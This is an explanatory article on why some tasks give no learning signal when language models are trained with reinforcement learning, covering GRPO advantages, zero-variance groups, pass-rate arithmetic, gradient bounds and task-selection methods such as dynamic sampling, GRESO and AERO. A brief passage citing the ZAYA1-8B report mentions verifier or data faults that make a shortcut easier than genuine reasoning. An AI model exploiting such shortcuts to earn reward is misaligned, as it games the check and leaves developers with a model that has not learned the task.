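# Why some tasks fail to give learning signal in reinforcement learning for language models

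## What does a language model learn from in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has been trained on a large body of text. They use it mainly for tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers and programs that can be run against tests.

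*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, without giving it worked solutions to copy at that stage. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

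Some tasks leave the model unchanged instead of contributing to such a gain, and others push it in the wrong direction. Difficulty explains only part of this. The reasons lie in the information available to the training algorithm at each step.

### One round of training

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To write a response, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a task, which researchers call the policy. The model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training changes, determine the probabilities. The base model is the model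 before the reinforcement learning run in question.

A training step begins by taking tasks from the training set and sampling several responses to each from the policy. Each complete response is called an attempt, or rollout. When the model uses tools or browses files, an attempt is the whole sequence of its actions. Attempts at the same task differ because each token is sampled at random. The attempts sampled for one task in one step form a group. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of 512 attempts.

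The verifier then scores the attempt. In mathematics, the verifier can be a simple rule. The task asks for the final answer in a fixed place, for example inside a box, and the rule compares it with a stored answer. For competition programming, the verifier compiles the submitted code and runs it on a set of test cases. Where no such check exists, as with most writing, a second model has to judge the attempt. The score is usually an outcome reward, a single score given at the end of the attempt, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, treats each task as a question paired with its own verifier. A fault in either the question or the verifier affects what the model learns.

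The pass rate of a task is the probability that one attempt by the current policy receives reward 1. It changes as the policy changes, and may rise from 0.02 early in training to 0.9 later. It also depends on the verifier, because it is defined by the reward rather than by whether the answer is correct.

A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If the pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

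pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 samples pass on a problem, so a single attempt succeeds about 25% of the time and a set of ten contains a success about 94% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that putting the observed pass fraction into the formula above consistently underestimates pass@k. The better procedure is to draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain at least one pass.

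Sixteen attempts are rarely enough to distinguish a pass rate of 0.001 from a pass rate of exactly zero, because a task with a pass rate of 0.001 has only about a 1.6% chance of at least one success (its pass@16). Over a thousand attempts, that chance rises to 63%, while it remains zero for a task with a pass rate of zero.

### From rewards to advantages

The reward alone is a poor guide to how the model should change, because a success is more worth reinforcing on a task the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always passes. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, which is an estimate of how well the model normally does on that task. The difference is called the attempt's advantage.

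An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), obtains the baseline from a second neural network, usually about as large as the model in training, which learns to predict the reward. That network is expensive, and its job is hard. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* notes that a long response may later revise or contradict its own opening, so that a partial response is weak evidence about the final score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. For attempt i with reward r_i, the advantage is

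A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

If two attempts in a group of eight pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The variance is the average of the squared distances, (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

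The algorithm gives every token in an attempt that attempt's advantage. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction to move the parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the sign of the advantage determines the direction of the change and its size determines the strength. In the example, the two passing responses become more likely and the six failing ones less likely. In a mixed group, a reward of 0 becomes a negative advantage, so failed attempts also affect the update.

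Now suppose that all eight attempts fail. The mean is 0, and every reward lies exactly at the mean, so the top of the fraction is 0 for every attempt. The standard deviation is 0 as well, which would make the result undefined. The version of the formula in Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this by adding a small constant to the denominator, and every advantage comes out as 0. If all eight attempts pass, the mean is 1, each reward again equals the mean, and every advantage is again 0. A group of either kind is a zero-variance group. The same calculation for other mixtures gives these values:

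| Passes in a group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

A lone success among failures receives the strongest push of any pass in the table, partly because its advantage is divided by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the attempts agree. Some researchers regard this as a bias and propose leaving the division out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a drawback of doing so, which is that questions with only a few correct attempts get less weight. Without the division, a lone pass in eight would have an advantage of 0.875 and a pass in an evenly split group 0.5, so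 the rare success would count 1.75 times as much instead of 2.65 times. With or without the division, a zero-variance group gives no learning signal, because the numerator is zero.

The model does not even learn from the eight failures to avoid what it tried. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, said of a model whose guesses are all wrong, "There is no learning signal whatsoever." But the full GRPO objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Because this penalty does not depend on the rewards, it can still move the parameters when every advantage is zero, though only back towards the reference copy, and it carries no information about the task.

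A group can also produce a gradient unrelated to solving the task. Guo and colleagues gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the format, which required placing the reasoning between set markers. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but two are correctly formatted, the rewards are again two 1s and six 0s, with advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The model learns the format, which may be useful, but a gradient is a learning signal for the task only if it makes correct responses more likely on average.

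It is harder to say how much the comparison within the group adds. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which GRPO did better on two benchmarks than a method that samples from the current policy, keeps the correct attempts and reinforces them all equally. The paper attributes this to GRPO's ability to penalise bad attempts and vary how strongly it reinforces or penalises each attempt. The result is consistent with that explanation, but GRPO also used scores from a trained reward model while the other method only checked the answer, and this difference could also have contributed.

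### Learning from a given answer

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses that it produced itself. Supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to train a model after its initial training on text, uses good responses to each task written by a person or another model. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those responses.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the objectives of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over responses drawn from the policy. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π(y* | x), where x is the task, y* is the supplied response and π(y* | x) is the probability the model gives to it. *DeepSeekMath* shows that the two gradients have the same form. Each is a sum over tokens, and each token's term is the direction that makes the token more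 likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for every token in the supplied responses. In GRPO it comes mainly from the advantage, and the responses have to come from the policy.

That last condition makes the practical difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a task has one correct response, which the model would produce once in a million attempts. With 16 attempts per visit to the task, reinforcement learning would need an average of 62,500 visits to get one success to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning can start on the first visit because the response is already in the training set, even if the model would never have produced it.

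*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from such training, reports that a search agent needed some supervised fine-tuning before its responses were well-formed enough for reinforcement learning to grade. A model that has never seen a tool's format will not invent it. The paper also says that imitation can teach only what somebody can demonstrate, and that a model that copies a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning can use tasks for which nobody has an example solution, provided that there is a way to tell good responses from bad ones.

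DeepSeek-R1-Zero could skip supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations because some of its base model's attempts were already passing. Guo and colleagues left this step out on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model explored. The supplement adds that human solutions often leave out the steps of reflection and checking that help a model. The base model's initial training text included a good deal of mathematics and code, which, according to the supplement, enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

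### Two tasks with a pass rate of zero

A model can have a pass rate of zero on two programming tasks for different reasons. One is a competition problem that needs an algorithm beyond the model's ability. The other asks for a function that sorts customer records, but its hidden tests call the function by a name that the description never mentions. On both tasks, every attempt in a group fails, so every advantage is zero. A stronger model would pass the competition problem, but both it and an experienced programmer would fail the sorting task unless they happened to guess the function's name.

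The rewards do not distinguish these two tasks, and a task can fail to give useful signal for more than two reasons. The description may omit something that the verifier checks, as in the sorting task. The verifier may be unreliable, rejecting correct attempts (false negatives) or accepting wrong ones (false positives), so the model may learn the wrong thing even from a mixed group. The task may require knowledge that the base model lacks, such as the commands of a software library released after its training text was collected. Or the model may have all the knowledge it needs but combine it correctly so rarely that no attempt in a group of practical size succeeds. Long tasks are also hard to learn from, even when some attempts pass, because a single reward after several hundred actions does not show which actions mattered. This is known as the credit assignment problem.

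## When does a hard task produce a gradient?

A zero-variance group gives no learning signal, but the same task may produce a mixed group the next time the model attempts it. What the model learns from a task over many visits depends on the average update across all the groups the policy could produce. A short derivation shows when that average is zero and why a task with rare successes differs from one with none.

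### The gradient as a covariance

Training tries to raise the pass rate p. For a task x, the pass rate is the sum, over every possible response y, of the probability of the response times its reward:

p = Σ π(y | x) r(y).

A change in the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards. The log-derivative trick, a rule of calculus that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses in its derivation, replaces the gradient of a probability with the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Let g(y) stand for ∇ log π(y | x), the direction in which to move the parameters to make response y more likely. Then

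∇p = Σ π(y | x) r(y) g(y) = E[r g].

E stands for the average over responses drawn from the policy, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient from a sample of responses.

The directions g(y) average to zero over the policy. The probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, and no change to the parameters can make every response more likely at once. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore leaves the average gradient as it was. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this point for any baseline that does not depend on the response, and adds that the baseline reduces the noise in the estimate. With the pass rate as the baseline,

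∇p = E[(r − p) g] = Cov(r, g).

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Here it measures how the reward varies with the parameter direction that makes each response more likely. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO estimates this covariance from one group of responses. On average, the estimate has the correct direction but is slightly too small, 7/8 of the true value in a group of eight, because the group mean includes each response's own reward.

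For rewards of 0 and 1, the covariance has a simpler form, which Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, use to compare training algorithms:

∇p = p(1 − p) (g_pass − g_fail).

Here g_pass is the average direction of the passing attempts and g_fail is the average direction of the failing attempts. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, falls to 0.0099 at 0.01, and is zero when every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

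Because all the directions average to zero, g_fail points the opposite way to g_pass and is p/(1 − p) times as long. At a pass rate of p = 0.01, it is 1/99 as long. Almost any response to a hard task fails, so moving away from the average failure gives little indication of how to pass, and most of the information comes from the few passes.

### Two conditions for a learning signal

The covariance is zero if the reward never varies, but it can also be zero when the reward varies a lot. Suppose a verifier ignores the response and passes half of all attempts at random. Nearly every group of eight then contains both passes and failures, so the advantages are not zero and each step changes the parameters. But these changes have no consistent direction, so they cancel over many steps.

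A learning signal therefore requires the reward to vary across attempts and to vary with correctness. Let c(y) be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The developer wants to follow Cov(c, g), while the algorithm follows Cov(r, g). The two are identical if the verifier makes no errors, but can differ if it does. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a simplified policy, that a verifier that accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones can make the model worse.

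An all-fail group is thus compatible with several situations, and sampling more attempts has a different effect in each:

| Gradient | Example | Effect of more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in this group, but not on average | The pass rate is 0.01 and all eight attempts fail | A pass eventually appears |
| Zero in every group | No response that the model can give will pass | None |
| Not zero in most groups, but zero on average | The verifier passes attempts at random | The random moves cancel more completely |
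| Wrong direction on average | The verifier favours wrong attempts, though most attempts still fail | The estimate of the wrong direction becomes more precise |

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of one language model, gives some practical support for separating the two conditions. It lists three usual causes of stalled learning: tasks that were too easy, tasks that were effectively impossible with the number of attempts available, and faults in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than genuine reasoning. The reward hardly varied on the easy and impossible tasks, but where there was a shortcut, it varied with whether the model used the shortcut.

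### The chance of a mixed group

A group of G independent attempts is mixed unless all of them pass, which has probability p^G, or all of them fail, which has probability (1 − p)^G. Hence

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Xia and colleagues point out that the chance of a group of G attempts containing both passes and failures is highest when the pass rate p is 0.5, and is close to G × p when p is small.

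| Pass rate | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At a pass rate of 0.01, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts contains both a pass and a failure. Larger groups are more likely to contain a pass because they have more attempts, and 230 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one. The pass rate stays the same, so one group of 64 contains as many passes on average as eight groups of eight.

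At a pass rate of exactly zero, (1 − p)^G equals 1 for every G, so no number of attempts produces a mixed group. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling, so an exact zero usually means that the verifier would accept none of the responses that fit within the length limit. A task whose only acceptable response has a probability of one in a trillion has a pass rate above zero, but the difference has no practical effect on a run with a few million attempts.

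A training set's average pass rate can hide how many groups contain no pass. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, calculate that 18.5% of groups of 16 contain no pass at a pass rate of 0.1, compared with 2.8% at 0.2. If half the tasks in a set have a pass rate of 0.2 and the other half have a pass rate of zero, the average is still 0.1, but 51% of the groups contain no pass.

Real training sets contain many tasks on which the model rarely or never succeeds. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses to each of 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a collection of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed all 50 times on about 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so on 25.8%. The models can probably solve some of these problems occasionally, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

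### How fast the pass rate rises

A mixed group produces an update, but the update may raise the pass rate very little. In the simplest case, the policy has only two possible responses, one correct and one wrong, and the verifier makes no errors. A single parameter z sets the pass rate, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The slope, dp/dz, is p(1 − p).

Since the pass rate is also the expected reward, that slope is the gradient that training follows. With a learning rate η, a step changes z by η p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the slope again gives the change in the pass rate:

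change in p ≈ η [p(1 − p)]^2.

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, for different reasons. When p is close to 0 or 1, the reward varies little, so the step in z is small. A given step in z also changes the pass rate less, because the curve of p against z is nearly flat there.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which in a large group is close to the square root of p(1 − p), removes half a power from the step:

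change in p ≈ η [p(1 − p)]^1.5.

Rad and colleagues derive this law for GRPO. They use p for the probability of the wrong response, but swapping p and 1 − p leaves the speed the same. The two laws give the following slowdowns relative to a task with a pass rate of 0.5:

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Slowdown without normalisation | Slowdown with GRPO's normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
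| 0.1 | 0.09 | 7.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 640 times | 127 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | about 62,600 times | about 3,960 times |

Rad and colleagues also solve the GRPO equation exactly and find that (2p − 1) / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, rises by the same amount at every step. This quantity is −31.6 at a pass rate of 0.001, −9.8 at 0.01 and 0 at 0.5. Of the steps a task takes to go from 0.001 to 0.5, 69% are therefore spent below 0.01, while a task that starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

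For groups of ordinary size, the figure of 127 understates how much faster the pass rate rises at 0.5 than at 0.01. At a pass rate of 0.01, the theoretical standard deviation of the reward is about 0.1. In groups of eight, however, the measured standard deviation is zero 92% of the time and at least 0.33 otherwise, averaging about 0.026. For the two-response policy, the step in z equals η times the measured standard deviation, so this average determines the speed. The pass rate then rises about 450 times faster at 0.5 than at 0.01.

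A real model has far more than two possible responses, and what it learns on one task changes its pass rate on others. A task with a pass rate of 0.001 may become solvable because the model has improved on easier tasks. The laws describe only what a task contributes through its own attempts.

The size of the gap also depends on what stays fixed in the comparison. Rad and colleagues fix the learning rate. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CurES*, instead fix how far the policy may move in one step. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and call its limit δ. To a close approximation for small steps, the pass rate can then rise by at most

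√(2δ p(1 − p)).

Under this cap, a task at 0.5 can gain only about five times as much as a task at 0.01. Where the curve is nearly flat, z can move a long way before the policy changes much, and the cap allows for this. Reaching the cap requires the natural gradient, an update method that Zeng and colleagues describe as usually too computationally demanding in practice. The cap limits what one step could achieve, while the laws above describe an ordinary gradient step.

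### Noise at low pass rates

The argument so far has been about the average gradient, but each training step estimates that gradient from only a handful of attempts, and the estimate can point in a very different direction. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of the estimates around it.

In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that for N attempts, with N at least 3, the ratio is below 4N p(1 − p) whenever the pass rate p is under 0.25 or over 0.75. The ratio therefore approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A notice on the preprint dated September 5, 2025 warns that the paper contains an issue under investigation and that its results and conclusions may change, so the exact bound is provisional.

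The conclusion for hard tasks does not depend on that theorem. Every group that is not mixed gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero, so if a share m of the groups is mixed, the average gradient comes entirely from that share. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the signal-to-noise ratio is then at most m / (1 − m). For groups of eight at a pass rate of 0.01, m is 0.077 and the ratio is at most 0.084. The variance of the noise is therefore at least 12 times the squared signal, and an algorithm would have to average at least 12 such groups to make the two equal. At a pass rate of 0.001, it would have to average at least 124.

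Groups with both passing and failing attempts also give noisy gradients. Zeng and colleagues split the variance of the gradient estimate into a part from passing attempts, weighted by p(1 − p)^2, and a part from failing ones, weighted by p^2(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.01, the ratio of these weights is 99 to 1. Unless the failing attempts have much larger gradients, nearly all the noise comes from the rare passes, which also carry most of the information. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* that at a low pass rate, the gradient depends on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed. If such an attempt contains an unnecessary detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the solution, and there are few other passes to average it out.

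Su and colleagues cite *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) for the statement that the signal-to-noise ratio is lowest at pass rates near zero. The paper's main finding, from large experiments with several models and datasets, is that models needed the fewest samples to make progress when they trained on tasks they had roughly a 50% chance of solving. This agrees with the speed laws, which peak at a pass rate of 0.5, but it is indirect evidence about the noise at 0.01.

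### Razin and colleagues' theorem and experiments

The link between reward variance and the gradient was already the subject of *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which predates GRPO. Its main theorem covers any reward between −1 and 1, including graded scores:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3).

V is the model's average reward on a given task, and ‖∇V‖ is the length of the gradient of V. L is the length of the response in tokens. γ measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can affect the model's raw token scores, taking the maximum over all positions and preceding texts. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to the task. If STD is close to zero, so is the gradient, even when the average reward is far below the maximum.

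The covariance form gives a similar limit, because the covariance of g with the reward cannot be longer than STD times the root-mean-square length of g. Both results are upper limits. For pass/fail rewards, lowering the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the theorem's limit only about threefold if L and γ stay the same, but the gradient may shrink much more.

Razin and colleagues extend the theorem to PPO, adding a term for how far the policy has moved since the current round of updates began. This term is zero at the start of the round. They also explain that Adam, a common optimiser, does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a task with a tiny gradient still contributes very little next to the others.

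To see how often this happens, the researchers used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with two small language models. They used GPT-2 for two of the datasets and T5-base for the other five, sampled ten responses to each input, and looked for inputs whose rewards were both low and almost constant. Three datasets, all assigned to T5-base, contained a considerable number of these inputs. They were NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text, ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table, and CommonGen. The model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its responses all earned roughly the same low reward.

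Reinforcement learning changed average rewards less for inputs whose rewards initially had a small standard deviation. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 after reinforcement learning and 0.05 after supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16.

These correlations could also arise because the model failed to find good responses in a large space. To test this, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact average gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels per example. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among those the model had learned to give. Reinforcement learning made very slow progress on these examples even with exact gradients, so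 poor sampling was not the only obstacle. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward.

For a simplified linear model, they also proved that the number of steps reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/STD^2, while the number supervised fine-tuning needs grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/STD. The two-response policy without normalisation behaves the same way. *RL2ML* (2026) explains this more generally. The vector g_pass equals ∇ log p, the direction that maximum-likelihood training on correct answers would follow, and the reinforcement learning gradient is p times that vector. At a pass rate p of 0.01, the gradient points the same way but is 100 times shorter.

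On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning with the default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101. Razin and colleagues tried larger learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output, but none of these runs did better than 0.080. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs, with 40% of the usual steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of inputs with almost constant rewards, which supports the proposed explanation, although it taught the model the form of the task at the same time.

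### What later work changed

Razin and colleagues used small models, did not use rewards learned from human feedback, and left open whether their findings would carry over to larger models. Later researchers adopted their central measure, reward variance. *VCRL* (2025) measures a task's value to the current model by dividing the variance of the group's rewards by the largest variance possible. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses reward variance for tasks with graded scores, such as code generation, where a pass rate has no clear meaning.

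Direct tests mostly support choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty. In a comparison in *HeaPA* (2026), choosing such tasks from a fixed set substantially improved on plain GRPO, though changing the set itself brought further gains. The result on very hard tasks also holds for larger models, since it follows from the arithmetic of the group. GRPO changed the weight of tasks with some successes. Decugis and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor in front of g_pass − g_fail from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which is larger. For a large group and a pass rate p of 0.01, this makes the update about ten times larger.

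Their experiments also suggest that a pass rate of 0.5 is not always best. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems and varied the weight given to harder problems. Emphasising hard problems made the updates more informative but also noisier. This trade-off favoured hard problems early in training, when the model still had to explore, and medium ones later. A method that adjusts the weights during training reached its best single-attempt score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 steps earlier for the larger one. The method also adjusts the balance between reinforcing passes and discouraging failures, so the speed-up cannot be attributed to the choice of difficulty alone.

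## Should training drop tasks on which every attempt scores the same?

A zero-variance group, in which every attempt scores the same, takes as much computation to sample as a mixed one. Le and colleagues found that sampling took about half the time of each training step on mathematics problems. Sampling takes longer for agents. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix software faults, and one attempt took about 15 minutes on average. Eight attempts that all fail therefore use about two hours of machine time without teaching the model anything. Some developers avoid or discard zero-variance groups, while others change the algorithm so that it can use them.

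### How common zero-variance groups are

The measured share of zero-variance tasks, those on which every attempt scores the same, varies widely. Le and colleagues found that these tasks made up between 30% and 99% of a batch, depending on the model, the dataset and the stage of training. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and the share of groups with mixed scores fell throughout the run, to about 20% near the end. Du and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on tasks they had already screened for difficulty. With the agent program OpenHands SDK, the zero-variance share rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the data to 51.4% in the third and last. With another agent program, OpenCode, it stayed at about 43.3%.

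These totals combine two opposite trends, since all-fail groups become rarer and all-pass groups become more common as a model improves. Le and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model at first solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, so nearly every group was all-fail, and the zero-variance share fell as the model learned. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on an easier dataset, and its zero-variance share rose because it came to solve more problems on all attempts. A fixed set of tasks can therefore suit a model at the start of a run and be too easy for it by the end.

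If a share s of the groups has zero variance, a developer must sample 1/(1 − s) times as many groups to collect a given number of groups with mixed scores. That is twice as many at 50%, five times as many at 80% and 50 times as many at 98%.

### A correlation of −0.86

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between all-fail groups and the quality of the trained model. They compared a plain version of GRPO with a stronger one at a series of checkpoints (saved states of the model during training). At each checkpoint they recorded the share of all-fail tasks and the test score as a fraction of the better of the two versions' scores. The two measures had a correlation of −0.86.

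Dividing by the better score removes the general rise in scores during training, which could have produced a correlation by itself, but other explanations remain. The all-fail share also measures how well the model solves its training tasks, so anything that makes one version stronger will lower the share and raise the test score, even if all-fail groups do no harm. The better version at each checkpoint scores exactly 1 by construction, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two training methods. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. To establish a cause, an experiment would have to change only the share of all-fail groups.

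### Discarding groups and predicting them

Dynamic sampling, part of a GRPO variant called DAPO, discards zero-variance groups (those whose rewards are all equal) after sampling them. It keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups, then updates the model. This loses no signal, because the discarded groups would have added nothing to the gradient. Refilling the batch makes each update less noisy, because the update averages over more mixed groups.

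Zheng and colleagues found that GRPO reached a higher average accuracy with dynamic sampling than without it, but at a much higher sampling cost. They therefore tried to predict which tasks would produce zero-variance groups. In their GRPO run, over 90% of the tasks that gave such a group in one pass through the data had also done so in an earlier pass. Their method, GRESO, skips a task with probability

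1 − q^z,

where z is the number of consecutive zero-variance groups that the task has produced most recently and q is the chance of sampling it again after one such group. With q = 0.5, the algorithm skips a task half the time after one zero-variance group and 87.5% of the time after three. It never excludes a task for good, because about 20% of the tasks that had once given a zero-variance group later gave a mixed one. Compared with dynamic sampling, GRESO made sampling up to 2.4 times faster and the whole of training up to 2.0 times faster, with comparable accuracy.

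Both methods look less attractive when plain GRPO may use the same number of attempts. Le and colleagues made this comparison, and their published scores give the following averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Attempts, 1.7B model | Accuracy, 1.7B model | Attempts, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 31.1% | 1 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited attempts | 1 | 30.6% | 1.53 | 35.1% |
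| Dynamic sampling, as many updates as GRPO | 2.45 | 32.9% | 5.29 | 49.6% |
| GRESO, as many updates as GRPO | 1.58 | 32.4% | 3.99 | 49.0% |

Attempts are given as multiples of the number GRPO used. For the smaller model, dynamic sampling helped only when it could use more than twice as many attempts as GRPO. The larger model's result was 35.1% because only about 2% of the tasks in a batch gave it any success at first, so the algorithm had to sample about 50 batches to fill one. Filling two batches took 1.53 times GRPO's attempts and allowed 32 updates, compared with GRPO's 1,056. Discarding groups requires the most extra sampling at the start of training on hard tasks, when every attempt fails in most groups.

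Zhang and colleagues instead move attempts from easy tasks to hard ones. Their method, AERO, has a budget of 16 attempts per task but uses only eight on each at first. The rest go into a shared pool, from which a task with eight failures receives two more attempts at a time until one passes or the pool is empty. This raised the share of tasks with at least one pass by 26%. The update then uses only some of the attempts, for example one pass and one failure from a task whose first pass came late. Total training compute fell by 48% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 47% for a 7-billion-parameter one, while accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Since the sampling budget did not change, most of this saving comes from updating on an average of 4.6 attempts per task instead of 16.

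### Screening tasks before training

A developer can also remove unsuitable tasks before the run starts. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 programming tasks and removed those that were invalid, too similar to others or impossible to grade reliably, which left 21,681. They then had another model, Qwen3.6-27B, attempt each remaining task four times, and kept the 2,699 tasks that it solved one, two or three times.

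Four attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A task with a pass rate of 0.5 has an 87.5% chance of being kept, compared with 34% at a pass rate of 0.1 and 4% at 0.01. The screen therefore removes most of the very hard but possible tasks, along with the impossible ones. It also measures the pass rate of a different model from the one being trained. The rough estimates and the difference between the models help explain why more than 40% of the groups were still zero-variance in the first pass through the selected tasks.

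Screening can take more attempts than the training itself. Du and colleagues screened 21,681 tasks with four attempts each, or about 87,000 attempts, while three training passes through 2,699 tasks with eight attempts each take about 65,000. They used the same screening for three training runs with different agent programs, which lowered the number of screening attempts per run.

To test whether the selection helped, they trained on four pools of 951 tasks each. One pool covered the whole selected range of difficulty, two covered its lower and upper halves, and the fourth was a random sample of unscreened tasks. The average solve rate on validation tasks after the early part of training was 0.671 for the full range, 0.670 for the upper half and 0.640 for the lower half. The model trained on unscreened tasks ended with the same solve rate it had at the start.

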